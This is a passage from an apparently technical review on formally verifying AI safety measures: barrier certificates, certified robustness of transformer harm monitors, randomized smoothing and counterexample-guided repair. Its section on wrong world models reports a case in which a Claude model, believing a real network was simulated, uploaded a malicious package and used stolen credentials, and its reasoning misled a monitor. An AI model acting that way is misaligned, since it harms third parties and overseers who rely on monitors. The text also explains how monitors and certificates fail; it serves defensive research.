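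"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of what humans want. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers probably belong at level 2, because they use a neural network to interpret rules written in ordinary English. Logical rules over learned labels, like some of FORGE's, are at level 4.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be hard to formalise. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A simpler proxy for harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

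Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification won't produce strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, and a model of the physical world is only an approximation. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but their proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing. Dickson cites one estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Misinformation from chatbots is even harder to guarantee against, because a developer can't know who will eventually read a reply, and so whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead out of context.

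Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being exact. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a government programme in this area, points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring zero failures. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model only has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen but doesn't have to predict what will.

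The cart shows both the strength of this reply and its cost. On a wet floor, nobody can predict whether the brakes will work at a given step. But suppose they can fail at most k more times before the cart stops. A failure is worst at the highest speed, where it costs v units of floor, so

B = d − v(v−1)/2 − kv

is a valid barrier function, with k as part of the state. Nobody has to know when the failures will come. With k = 2, a cart at speed 5 needs 20 units of floor instead of 10. If the model allowed any number of failures, no distance would be enough. A useful over-approximation therefore has to exclude some possibilities, and someone has to justify excluding them.

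That is hard to do for people. The safest model of a reader allows any reaction to any sentence, and under that model almost no informative reply passes. One commenter on the defence asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Even according to the defence, formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable because natural language is so open a domain, and the approach is better used on well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

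Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the necessary models of biology are far beyond the state of the art. The defence answers that checking whether a virus can infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. One could instead model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject anything that might let the virus in. This over-approximation would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson notes that a DNA sequence could also do damage if someone inserted it directly into human cells.

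### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. But this calculation assumes that errors arise at a small rate per step, so it doesn't account for an error that is present from the start.

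*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases of that kind. In each, a Claude model in a hacking exercise was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 obtained a disposable email address, registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. If nothing could leave the simulation, these steps would have hurt no one, so a correct proof based on that assumption would have certified every step as safe.

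Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI recommend a runtime monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to a backup when they don't match. The commenter who called useful over-approximations risible said that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor can check. But the check has to be independent of the agent. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that the internet was real but kept reasoning that it was a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the reasoning misled the monitor too, and it missed the incident. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Testing the network connection directly before the exercise began would have exposed the false assumption.

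### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is backing work on these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme at first and is now its technical adviser. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in the physical economy behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build a consensus that it should be deployed only that way.

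The plan has since changed. ARIA (2025) stopped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves that stage's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will run to completion.

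Ammann still lists barrier functions among the certificates that the tools should support, and wants the tools to store counterexamples and feed them back into the search for a proof. One of the thesis's example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, a baseline close to Richens and colleagues' default action. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

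ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about physical systems. But it moves the next demonstrations to software, where Hatfield-Dodds and other critics already supported formal verification. The harder claim, that world models can be good enough for physical and social settings, will be tested less than the original plan promised.

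The table compares four settings against the requirements for a barrier certificate. "Bounded tools" means a fixed set of tools, with software recording all of their effects. An "open-ended agent" can use the internet and interact freely with people.

| Setting | Complete state | Transition model | Unsafe set | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | yes for the text, no for the reader's intentions | exact for the text, none for what readers do with it | definable for listed content, not for later injury | usually, by refusing |
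| Hidden state at one layer and token | no, since earlier tokens also affect what follows | no, unless the state includes the earlier activations | only through learned labels | stopping the reply usually works, but steering may not |
| Bounded tools | yes, if the records are accurate | yes, if the list of possible events is complete | yes, for rules about recorded facts | often, if the gate can block or reverse actions |
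| Open-ended agent | no | only for parts of its environment | only for some harms | not always |

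## Whether a language-model monitor can be verified at its real size

Suppose a developer accepts learned labels as the definition of harm and wants a proof about the monitor itself. A monitor that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, which is far too many to test one by one. A proof therefore has to cover whole regions of inputs at once. The proofs for neural barrier certificates do this, but for networks that take at most eight numbers as input. Language-model monitors are transformers, which represent every token by hundreds or thousands of numbers and pass them through many layers.

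### Robustness, correctness and invariance

Papers on verified monitors make claims of very different strength. Let s(x) be the monitor's harm score for an input x, and suppose the gate blocks anything that scores above τ. A proof could then establish:

- robustness near a known example: given one harmful text x₀, s(x) > τ for every x within a certain distance of x₀;
- correctness over a region: s(x) > τ for every harmful x in the region, and s(x) ≤ τ for every harmless one;
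- invariance over time: from any state in the safe set, everything the gate allows leads to another state in the safe set.

A barrier certificate proves invariance, while nearly all the published proofs about language models concern robustness. A robust monitor isn't necessarily correct. For example, one that gives every input the same high score is perfectly robust, but it blocks all harmless text. Even a correct monitor may not establish invariance, since the cart's crash detector classifies every state correctly and still fails as a barrier function.

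### Why small neighbourhoods mean little for words

Much of the early work on verifying neural networks dealt with images. If every pixel changes in brightness by at most one part in 255, the result is still an image, and people see no difference. A proof that covers every such change therefore covers real images, and the right answer is almost certainly the same for all of them.

Words have no such neighbourhoods, because a transformer turns each token into a vector and almost every possible vector belongs to no token. A small ball around the vector for "thoughtful" contains only that word, so a proof about the ball covers no other sentence. A ball big enough to reach "polite" may also include words with quite different meanings. Even swapping near-synonyms can change a language model's output. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with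 "polite" in a comment about an airline changes the model's reading from positive to negative.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap. They studied classifiers that recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A verifier could prove more of the balls around known questions when the balls were smaller, but smaller balls contained fewer unseen questions. Boxes around a question and its rewordings, rotated to fit those points, did better on both counts.

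A box built around rewordings of a sentence can also contain sentences that mean something else. When Casadio and colleagues had the chatbot Vicuna rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced a different question, about whether someone enjoys conversation. If that question falls inside the box, a proof that the classifier gives everything in the box the same label also proves that it mislabels the question. Their proofs also don't cover the separate model that turns each sentence into a vector, so they don't limit where that model places a new sentence.

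### Bounds through attention

To prove something about the text itself, a verifier has to carry bounds through the whole transformer, and the hard part is attention. For each token, an attention head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant token j is to the current token by multiplying the current token's query and token j's key entry by entry and summing the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

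In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights. In attention, it multiplies varying quantities by each other. Suppose one entry q of the query and one entry k of the key both lie between −1 and 1. The product trick from the bounds on barrier functions gives two linear lower limits:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1 and qk ≥ q + k − 1.

The first limit is exact at q = k = −1 and the second at q = k = 1. At q = k = 0, both give −1, although the product is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of the two limits and searches for the weights that give the tightest bound on the network's final output.

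The bounds also lose information about how quantities vary together. Take an attention head with two tokens whose values are 1 and −1. Its output is tanh((s₁ − s₂)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. If the two keys are equal, the scores are always equal and the output is exactly 0. But a verifier given only that each score lies between −1 and 1 has to allow for s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, so its best possible bounds are −0.76 and 0.76. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the tightest bound that score ranges alone permit. A tighter bound has to use the relations between the scores, or between scores and values.

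Each layer's bounds become the next layer's inputs, so any looseness in them compounds. If every layer made the range twice as wide as it should be, the final range would be 4,096 times too wide after 12 layers and over four billion times too wide after 32.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, measured the slack in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Some of the slack arises because standard bound propagation treats each operation separately. Suppose an attacker may move a token's vector by a total distance of up to ρ. The attacker can move one coordinate by ρ or many coordinates by smaller amounts, but can't move every coordinate by ρ at once. A verifier that bounds the coordinates one at a time has to allow for that impossible case. In layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its variance, this makes the bound on one term 767 times too large.

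Ataei compared bounds for a whole GPT-2 block (attention followed by an ordinary feed-forward network), looking at the part of its response that a linear approximation leaves out. Treating operations separately was predicted to loosen the bounds by a median factor of 140. The bounds from CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, were somewhat looser than predicted. These tests moved a single token's vector by at most 0.2% of its length, which is usually much less than swapping one word for another would move it.

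Ataei's own method keeps the terms of an attention head together. When every token could move by 1% of its length, CROWN typically overestimated a head's worst output by more than twice the distance the output could actually move. Ataei's method overestimated it by about a tenth of that distance, but took 22 seconds per head and position, compared with a few hundredths of a second for CROWN. It handles one head at a time, and Ataei leaves extending it through many layers to future work.

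Computational complexity limits how much such methods can improve. Ataei proves that finding an attention head's exact worst case is NP-hard when each token ranges over a box and the query varies too, even with two tokens, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. If an attacker instead picks each token from a list, as in text, the exact answer for one head is easy to compute. But it isn't clear that the computation stays easy after the first layer, where attention mixes the tokens. With ten alternatives at each of ten positions, the vectors entering the second layer can take ten billion combinations of values.

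Liu and colleagues computed bounds for whole networks, including sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact model with four. In each task, they let one word's vector vary within a small ball and kept the rest of the sentence fixed. Their better method barely improved on a method from 2020 for one-layer models, but for six layers it certified balls up to 3.6 times as large. This growing advantage is consistent with slack accumulating with depth. Their standard models omit the variance from layer normalisation, which removes the step with the factor of 767. A current monitor has many more layers, and its developers would want to cover changes to far more than one word. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes work on verifying transformers as sparse so far.

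### Certificates from random masking

Randomized smoothing needs only the monitor's outputs, so it works for models of any size and for models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface. The gate makes many copies of the input, hides a random share of the tokens in each, runs the monitor on every copy, and blocks the input if the monitor flags more than a share τ of the copies.

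The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose the gate hides each token with probability β, and an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful text. With probability βᵈ, the masking hides all d of them, and the copy is then exactly what the original text would have produced. In every other case, assume the worst, that the monitor flags the original's copy and misses the attacker's. If the monitor flags a share p of the original's copies, it therefore flags at least

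p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the attacker's copies. Even with p = 1, this is only βᵈ, which shrinks quickly as d grows. The table shows the largest d for which βᵈ is above the threshold. This is the most changes that masking could certify for a monitor that flags every copy of the original.

| Share of tokens hidden (β) | τ = 0.000046 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
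| 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | over 90 | 21 | 6 |

With a majority vote (τ = 0.5), the gate must hide most of the text to certify against even a single change. A monitor given only a tenth of the words will seldom detect a harmful request.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, chose the threshold in the first column. They turned several language models into harm detectors by changing their instructions, and tested them on 50 short harmful requests. With β = 0.1, the certificate for GPT-4o covered an average of 2.00 token substitutions when they hid tokens and 2.02 when they replaced tokens with random ones. GPT-4o seems to be the largest harm detector with a certificate of this kind.

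A certificate for two substitutions covers about 165 billion variants of a 12-token request that differ from it in exactly two places, far more than anyone could test. Two substitutions is also close to the most that a correct monitor could certify. Changing one or two words may make a dangerous request harmless, and by the researchers' own annotation, requests stay harmful under any 2.12 substitutions on average. A larger certificate would force the detector to block some harmless requests. Attackers, however, go beyond two substitutions by rewriting the whole request, translating it or spreading it over several messages.

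The threshold is the weak point, because at τ = 0.000046 the gate blocks a harmless prompt if the detector flags as few as 47 of every million copies. Chen and colleagues set this value using harmless prompts from a standard test, but they don't present it as an estimate of the false-alarm rate in general use. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 for a few representative cases, the certified number of changes fell to zero, as expected from the table's first row.

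Longer texts don't help much. Repeating each request five times should make the harmful meaning far harder to remove, and according to the annotation it would survive 14.6 substitutions. But for Llama-3-8B with β = 0.1, the certificate rose only from 1.82 to 3.88, just under the limit of 4 in the table.

Chen and colleagues also considered attacks that add text after a request. They kept the first ten tokens fixed and randomised the rest, including some padding. With β = 0.25, the certificate for Llama-3-8B covered about 6.5 substitutions in the randomised part, whereas the standard attack of this type adds 20 tokens. With β = 1, it covered any number of substitutions, because the gate's output then doesn't depend on anything after the tenth token, where an attacker could put the harmful part of a request.

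Other smoothing methods cover other kinds of changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random, which covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. CluCERT, the method of Wang and colleagues, covers synonyms and works with large language models. It has a language model pick out the most informative words and counts changes only among those. But an attacker edits the full text, and an edit could change which words the model picks. CluCERT also fills the hidden positions with synonyms of the hidden words. The masking argument requires the two texts to produce identical copies once the changed words are hidden, but these copies may differ because the attacker's word and the original may have different synonyms.

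All these methods need many runs of the monitor. The standard procedure that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to speed up takes about 2,000 runs per input. If one run takes 1% as much compute as the guarded model's reply, which is roughly what Anthropic's latest classifiers add, then 2,000 runs take 20 times as much compute as the reply. The GPT-4o certificates used a million samples per prompt. Even in ordinary use, a gate with that threshold (a share of 0.000046, or one copy in about 22,000) would need tens of thousands of runs.

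### Boxes around harmful text

The methods so far start from a known text and prove that small changes to it don't affect the monitor's output. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove something stronger, that a classifier is correct over a region. They analyzed only the classifier's last step, where the mathematics is simple.

The transformer compresses the entire input into one vector x, its last hidden state. The classifier's final layer, or head, computes a weighted sum z = w · x + b and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

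s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The score rises whenever z rises, so the lowest score in a region occurs where z is lowest. For a box in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, that point is easy to find. Each coordinate contributes wᵢxᵢ independently of the others, so take lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and uᵢ if it is negative. The minimum is

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, z_min is a counterexample. The check is exact, and its running time grows linearly with the number of coordinates.

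For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and take the box with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 3. The worst corner is (1, 3), where z = 2 − 3 = −1 and the score is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier does not flag that corner, so the box fails. The centre of the box scores 0.82, and the classifier flags eleven twelfths of the box's area. Random testing would usually take several points to find the fault, while the formula gives the worst corner directly.

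Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on AEGIS 2.0, a general safety dataset. They took 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, and recorded the last hidden state for each. Following Casadio and colleagues' method, they drew one box around all 10,000 hidden states and rotated it to fit them. They also grouped the states into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

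Kezins and colleagues also described the points by a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped distributions, as an alternative to boxes. A weighted sum of normally distributed coordinates is also normally distributed, so the probability that z exceeds a threshold has a simple formula. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the coordinates are independent and each has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Then z has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.12, and the classifier flags 91% of the distribution. They call this percentage the certified coverage.

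Each classifier had two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balances misses and false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen exchanges. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful exchange in that set.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test exchanges caught at that threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
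| Single box | failed | failed | failed |
| Cluster boxes | failed | failed | failed |
| Gaussian coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The boxes failed at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that good test results are no substitute for verification.

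### Why the boxes had to fail

The last row of the table shows that each classifier scored at least one of the 10,000 harmful exchanges far below both thresholds. A box drawn around all 10,000 points contains that exchange, so it could not have passed. Kezins and colleagues report this and take it as a sign that the holes are real. They are right, and the two missed exchanges printed in the paper are plainly hateful lists of remarks about women and Chinese people. But running the classifiers on the 10,000 exchanges was enough to find these misses, without any geometry.

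Llama's result on the test set was perfect, but with no misses in 100 independent examples, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same examples, which makes the result look better than it is.

Even if the classifier had caught all 10,000, the box might still have failed because of a point that may not correspond to any text. In the two-coordinate example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 3) define a box with sides parallel to the axes. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.73, so the classifier flags both. It also flags every point on the line between them, because z changes steadily from one to the other. It misses the corner (1, 3), which combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (2, 3), and perhaps no text produces that combination.

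Likewise, if a linear head flags every example in a set of any size, it also flags every weighted average of those examples. Checking the smallest convex region around the examples is therefore equivalent to running the classifier on them. A box adds only points outside that region, which are the points we have the least reason to think represent harmful text. Rotating the box to fit the data leaves fewer of these points but doesn't eliminate them.

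A counterexample from such a box is also hard to use. Kezins and colleagues note that they can't turn it back into text, which matters for repairing the classifier. To find out whether any text reaches the missed corner, a verifier would have to work backwards through the whole transformer, which the method was designed to avoid.

As well as being too large, the boxes leave out many harmful exchanges. Kezins and colleagues rebuilt them from 9,900 of the harmful exchanges and checked whether they contained the other 100. Llama's single box contained only 23% of these, and using several boxes raised the figure to at most 28%. Even a proof for the single box would not have covered 77% of new harmful examples from the same dataset, let alone examples from someone trying to avoid the box.

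The researchers attribute the low figure to Llama spreading its representations of harm widely. The number of coordinates may explain much of it. A new example falls outside the box if any of its coordinates is higher or lower than in all 9,900 others, and each coordinate has a 2 in 9,901 chance of this. If the coordinates were independent, a new example would land inside GPT-2's 768-coordinate box 86% of the time, close to the measured 83%, and inside Llama's 4,096-coordinate box 44% of the time. Fitting the rotation to the same 9,900 points probably lowers Llama's figure further.

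GPT-2's box has the opposite fault, because it also contains at least 44 of the 100 harmless exchanges. A classifier that passed the check on this box would have to flag every harmless exchange inside it, so passing would indicate a high false-alarm rate.

The Gaussian coverage figures avoid the problem of corners, but they are probabilities under a fitted distribution. They also differ from the direct test results. BERT caught 86% of the harmful test exchanges but has a coverage of 55%, and Llama caught all 100 but has a coverage of 80%. Either the Gaussians fit the hidden states badly or the 100 test exchanges are not typical. The share of the 10,000 exchanges that each classifier flags would estimate the same quantity without assuming a distribution shape. Like the probability bounds for calibrated thresholds, the coverage figures don't apply to an attacker who looks for the part of the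 distribution that the classifier misses.

Kezins and colleagues showed that an exact check of the last layer is practical for a model with eight billion weights. All the experiments together took about four hours on graphics processors. The formula would be more informative if the harmful region were defined to contain most new harmful texts, few harmless ones and little empty space. Nobody has such a definition yet, and the paper's results suggest that boxes won't provide one for large models.

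### From a verified classifier to a barrier

Verifying a box would show that the monitor is correct at one moment. It wouldn't show that a conversation or an agent stays in a safe set, because it involves no transition model. In a chat where refusing is always safe, a monitor that was correct about every harmful text would be enough to keep the conversation in the safe set. For an agent, the verifier would also have to check the monitor's output on every state that an allowed action could produce.

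The verifier can leave the guarded model out of the proof by assuming that it might write anything, which is also the assumption behind a gate on tool calls. Only the monitor and the environment then need analysis, so a small, separate monitor that reads text is easier to verify than a large one, though it will probably recognise less harm.

This is a problem for the monitors now in use that need the least compute. The first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ is a linear probe on the guarded model's hidden state, so the box formula would apply to it exactly. But a proof about which texts the probe catches would also have to cover how the guarded model, one of the largest networks in existence, turns each text into that hidden state. Liu and colleagues verified networks with at most six layers, and allowed only one word to change slightly.

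## Whether monitors can be repaired from counterexamples

Every classifier that Kezins and colleagues checked failed. For a neural barrier function, a failed check starts another round of training on the counterexample. Developers of harm monitors do something similar when they attack a monitor, collect the attacks that got through, and retrain it on them. The table shows which parts of the two training loops correspond.

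| Part of the loop | Neural barrier certificate | Harm monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | trains a small network on sampled states | trains a language model or probe on labelled text |
| Verifier | proves the conditions or finds a violation | red-teamers and attack programs, which can find failures but can't rule them out |
| Counterexample | a state that breaks a condition | a text or tool call that the monitor seems to misjudge |
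| Label | follows from the written condition | a person or a judge model decides |
| Stopping rule | no counterexample exists | a test score, a deadline or a budget |

### A loop with a real verifier

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, ran the complete loop on a network that resembles a small harm monitor. The network scores how appropriate eight household actions would be for a robot, given 28 numbers that describe the room. They used data from 11,050 scenes, with scores averaged over human raters. One rule required mopping the floor to score no higher than any other action when a child is within 0.6 metres.

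In each round, a solver searches for up to 50 inputs that break the rule. For each input found, an optimiser finds the scores that obey the rule and are closest to the network's own. The learner adds these corrected examples to the data, along with others sampled around them, and trains a new network from random weights.

The loop ended with a proof for all 15 combinations of network size and learning rate, after 16 to 65 rounds and at most two and a half hours. Test error hardly changed. The loop was less predictable for a second rule, which compares the network's scores in two scenes. Some networks passed after two rounds, but one needed 136 rounds and 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The largest network had only 100 hidden neurons.

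The rule determined which scores were acceptable, so nobody had to judge the counterexamples. The rule also took precedence over the human raters, whose scores broke it in three quarters of the scenes where a child was within 0.6 metres (about 2% of all scenes). A developer who uses this method has to trust the rule more than the raters.

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run forever. They expect it to end with high probability, because learning theory shows that such a rule can be learned from a finite sample. That argument seems too weak, since those results bound a network's average error and the solver accepts no errors.

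### When the search finds nothing

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, distinguish a verifier, which always finds a counterexample if one exists, from a falsifier, which may miss some. Red-teamers and attack programs are falsifiers. When Boetius and colleagues repaired a network that reads handwritten digits, they first ran a falsifier, which was about ten times faster than the verifier, until it found nothing more. They then switched to the verifier, which often found further counterexamples, and the network needed several more repairs. Developers of a language-model monitor have no verifier, so they have to stop when their falsifiers find nothing more, even though counterexamples may remain.

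Whether repair finishes can also depend on which counterexamples the learner gets. Suppose a weight θ has to be at least as large as every number x between 0 and 1. If the learner raises θ only enough to fix each counterexample, counterexamples that are only slightly larger than θ can keep it below 1/2 forever, as with the weight in the cart's formula. The worst violation, x = 1, completes the repair in one step. In practice, Boetius and colleagues found that repair usually worked with the first counterexample found, and often took less time than with the worst one. The possibility that repair never finishes is still a reason for caution in red teaming, where people normally report the first attack that works.

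A monitor that searches for its own failures can also be repaired only from the failures it detects. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that retrains when incoming prompts look unlike its training data. Just after training on each of ten attack types, it blocked every test attack of that type. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, which reads like ordinary text. The detector didn't flag this text as unusual, so the guardrail never retrained, and its F1 score was 18.8 out of 100.

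Testing a repaired monitor on old attacks can also overstate its robustness. Sharma and colleagues found that an improved classifier stopped more attacks from earlier red teaming than its predecessor did. They caution that the figures may not be representative, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

### Judging the counterexamples

An automated repair loop usually relies on a judge model to decide whether an attack has really produced harmful output. In an experiment reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), attack programs produced outputs from four open models, and a judge model flagged some as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs and rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. Adding all 6,642 to the training data as missed harms would mostly train the monitor to block harmless text.

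On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Voting wouldn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

These figures overstate how often judges err in ordinary use, since the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But a repair loop selects its examples in the same way. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts yield about ten false counterexamples for a request that the model never answered.

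Human labels also depend on what counts as harmful. The raters counted an output as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if the code would not run. A developer who counts only usable help as harmful would label some of the same outputs harmless, and so would repair the monitor differently.

### Counterexamples that match no text

A solver that searches a region of hidden states doesn't need a judge, because the developer has already declared everything in the region harmful. But the point it returns may not correspond to any text, because of the embedding gap that Casadio and colleagues described.

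Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, explain why such gaps exist. A model with a limited context length can read only finitely many texts, so it can reach only finitely many hidden states, while a region contains infinitely many points. They prove that, with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts, adding a typical steering vector to a hidden state gives a state that no prompt produces. They also looked for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models, and found none.

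The theorem rules out only exact matches. There could still be a text whose hidden state is a billionth of a unit from the counterexample, and it would get practically the same score. A counterexample with no matching text may therefore be near a real failure or not, and the developer can't easily find out which. Repairing the classifier anyway is safe only if the repair doesn't make it flag harmless text.

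### Repairing the last layer

The two-coordinate box from the earlier check shows when a repair is possible. Every point in the box, where x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 3, counts as harmful. The classifier flags a point if z = w · x + b is above zero. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, it missed the corner (1, 3), where z = −1.

Changing the final layer to w = (2, 0) and b = −1 repairs the classifier. Now z = 2x₁ − 1 is at least 1 everywhere in the box, so the classifier flags the whole box. It still lets through a harmless text at (0, 0), where z = −1.

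Now suppose another harmless text lies at (1.5, 1), inside the box. A classifier that flags the whole box has to flag this text too. Changing the weights can't fix this, and neither can a more complicated classifier that uses the same two features. GPT-2's box has the same problem because it also contained many harmless exchanges.

A weighted sum still fails if the developer gives up the box and asks only that the classifier flag two known harmful texts, at (1, 0) and (2, 3), and pass the two harmless ones. The line segment between the harmful points crosses the one between the harmless points at (9/7, 6/7). Because z is a weighted sum, flagging both harmful texts would require it to be above zero at the crossing, but passing both harmless texts would require it to be at or below zero there. A classifier with a curved boundary could separate the four points, but the simple corner formula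 would no longer verify it. The developer could instead retrain the encoder, the part of the network that turns text into these features.

If valid weights exist, the loop can find them. Boetius and colleagues prove that counterexample-guided repair always ends for a linear classifier and a box, provided that the verifier returns the worst corner each time. A box has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new ones. But a box with 768 coordinates has about 10²³¹ corners, too many to give a useful limit on the running time. They left open whether the loop always ends for networks with several layers and a bounded set of inputs.

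A developer can skip the loop for the last layer. With c as the centre of the box and rᵢ as its half-width along coordinate i, the earlier formula for the lowest z becomes

w · c + b − Σ rᵢ|wᵢ|.

Suppose we require this value to be at least some small positive number, and z to be at most zero for each harmless example. Replacing each |wᵢ| with an extra variable then gives a linear program. Standard software can solve such programs with thousands of coordinates, either finding valid weights or proving that none exist.

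Boetius and colleagues used a similar shortcut to repair linear models that predict where records are stored in a database. At the stricter of two error limits, the shortcut repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that used a loop. Since the shortcut finds a repair whenever one exists, the other 28% presumably could not be repaired.

For a harm monitor, this repair would guarantee that the classifier flags every text whose hidden state lies in the box and passes every harmless example on the list. The protection depends on how many harmful texts land in the box, and most new harmful texts fell outside Llama's box. The guarantee also holds only if the encoder doesn't change.

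### When the encoder changes

Retraining the encoder moves the hidden states. Suppose it shifts every state in the example one unit to the left. The harmful text that was at (1, 0) is now at (0, 0), where the repaired classifier has z = −1 and lets it through. The proof about the box is still correct, but this text is no longer in the box.

The developer can draw a new box and check it, which takes little computation for a single layer. But the box then changes whenever the encoder does, and the termination proof assumes a fixed region. A repair to the encoder may create new failures in the new box, so the process is not guaranteed to terminate.

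A linear probe has this problem whenever developers update the guarded model, because that model is the probe's encoder. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe, and the harmful states drifted across the probe's boundary until it flagged none of them. A newly trained probe could still have separated them from the harmless ones. Probes that the researchers refitted during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees. An ordinary update doesn't train the model against the probe, so it would probably do less damage.

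The experiment in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large random change breaks a frozen toxicity classifier. Sahoo and colleagues added random noise to the vectors the classifier reads, and its ability to separate toxic comments from harmless ones fell to chance. They describe the noise as a drift of about one degree and argue that even tiny changes can break a classifier. By their own formula, however, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees, which makes the result less surprising. They also note that real updates may move the vectors differently. Their advice to retrain and retest such classifiers after every model update is still sensible.

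### What retraining achieves

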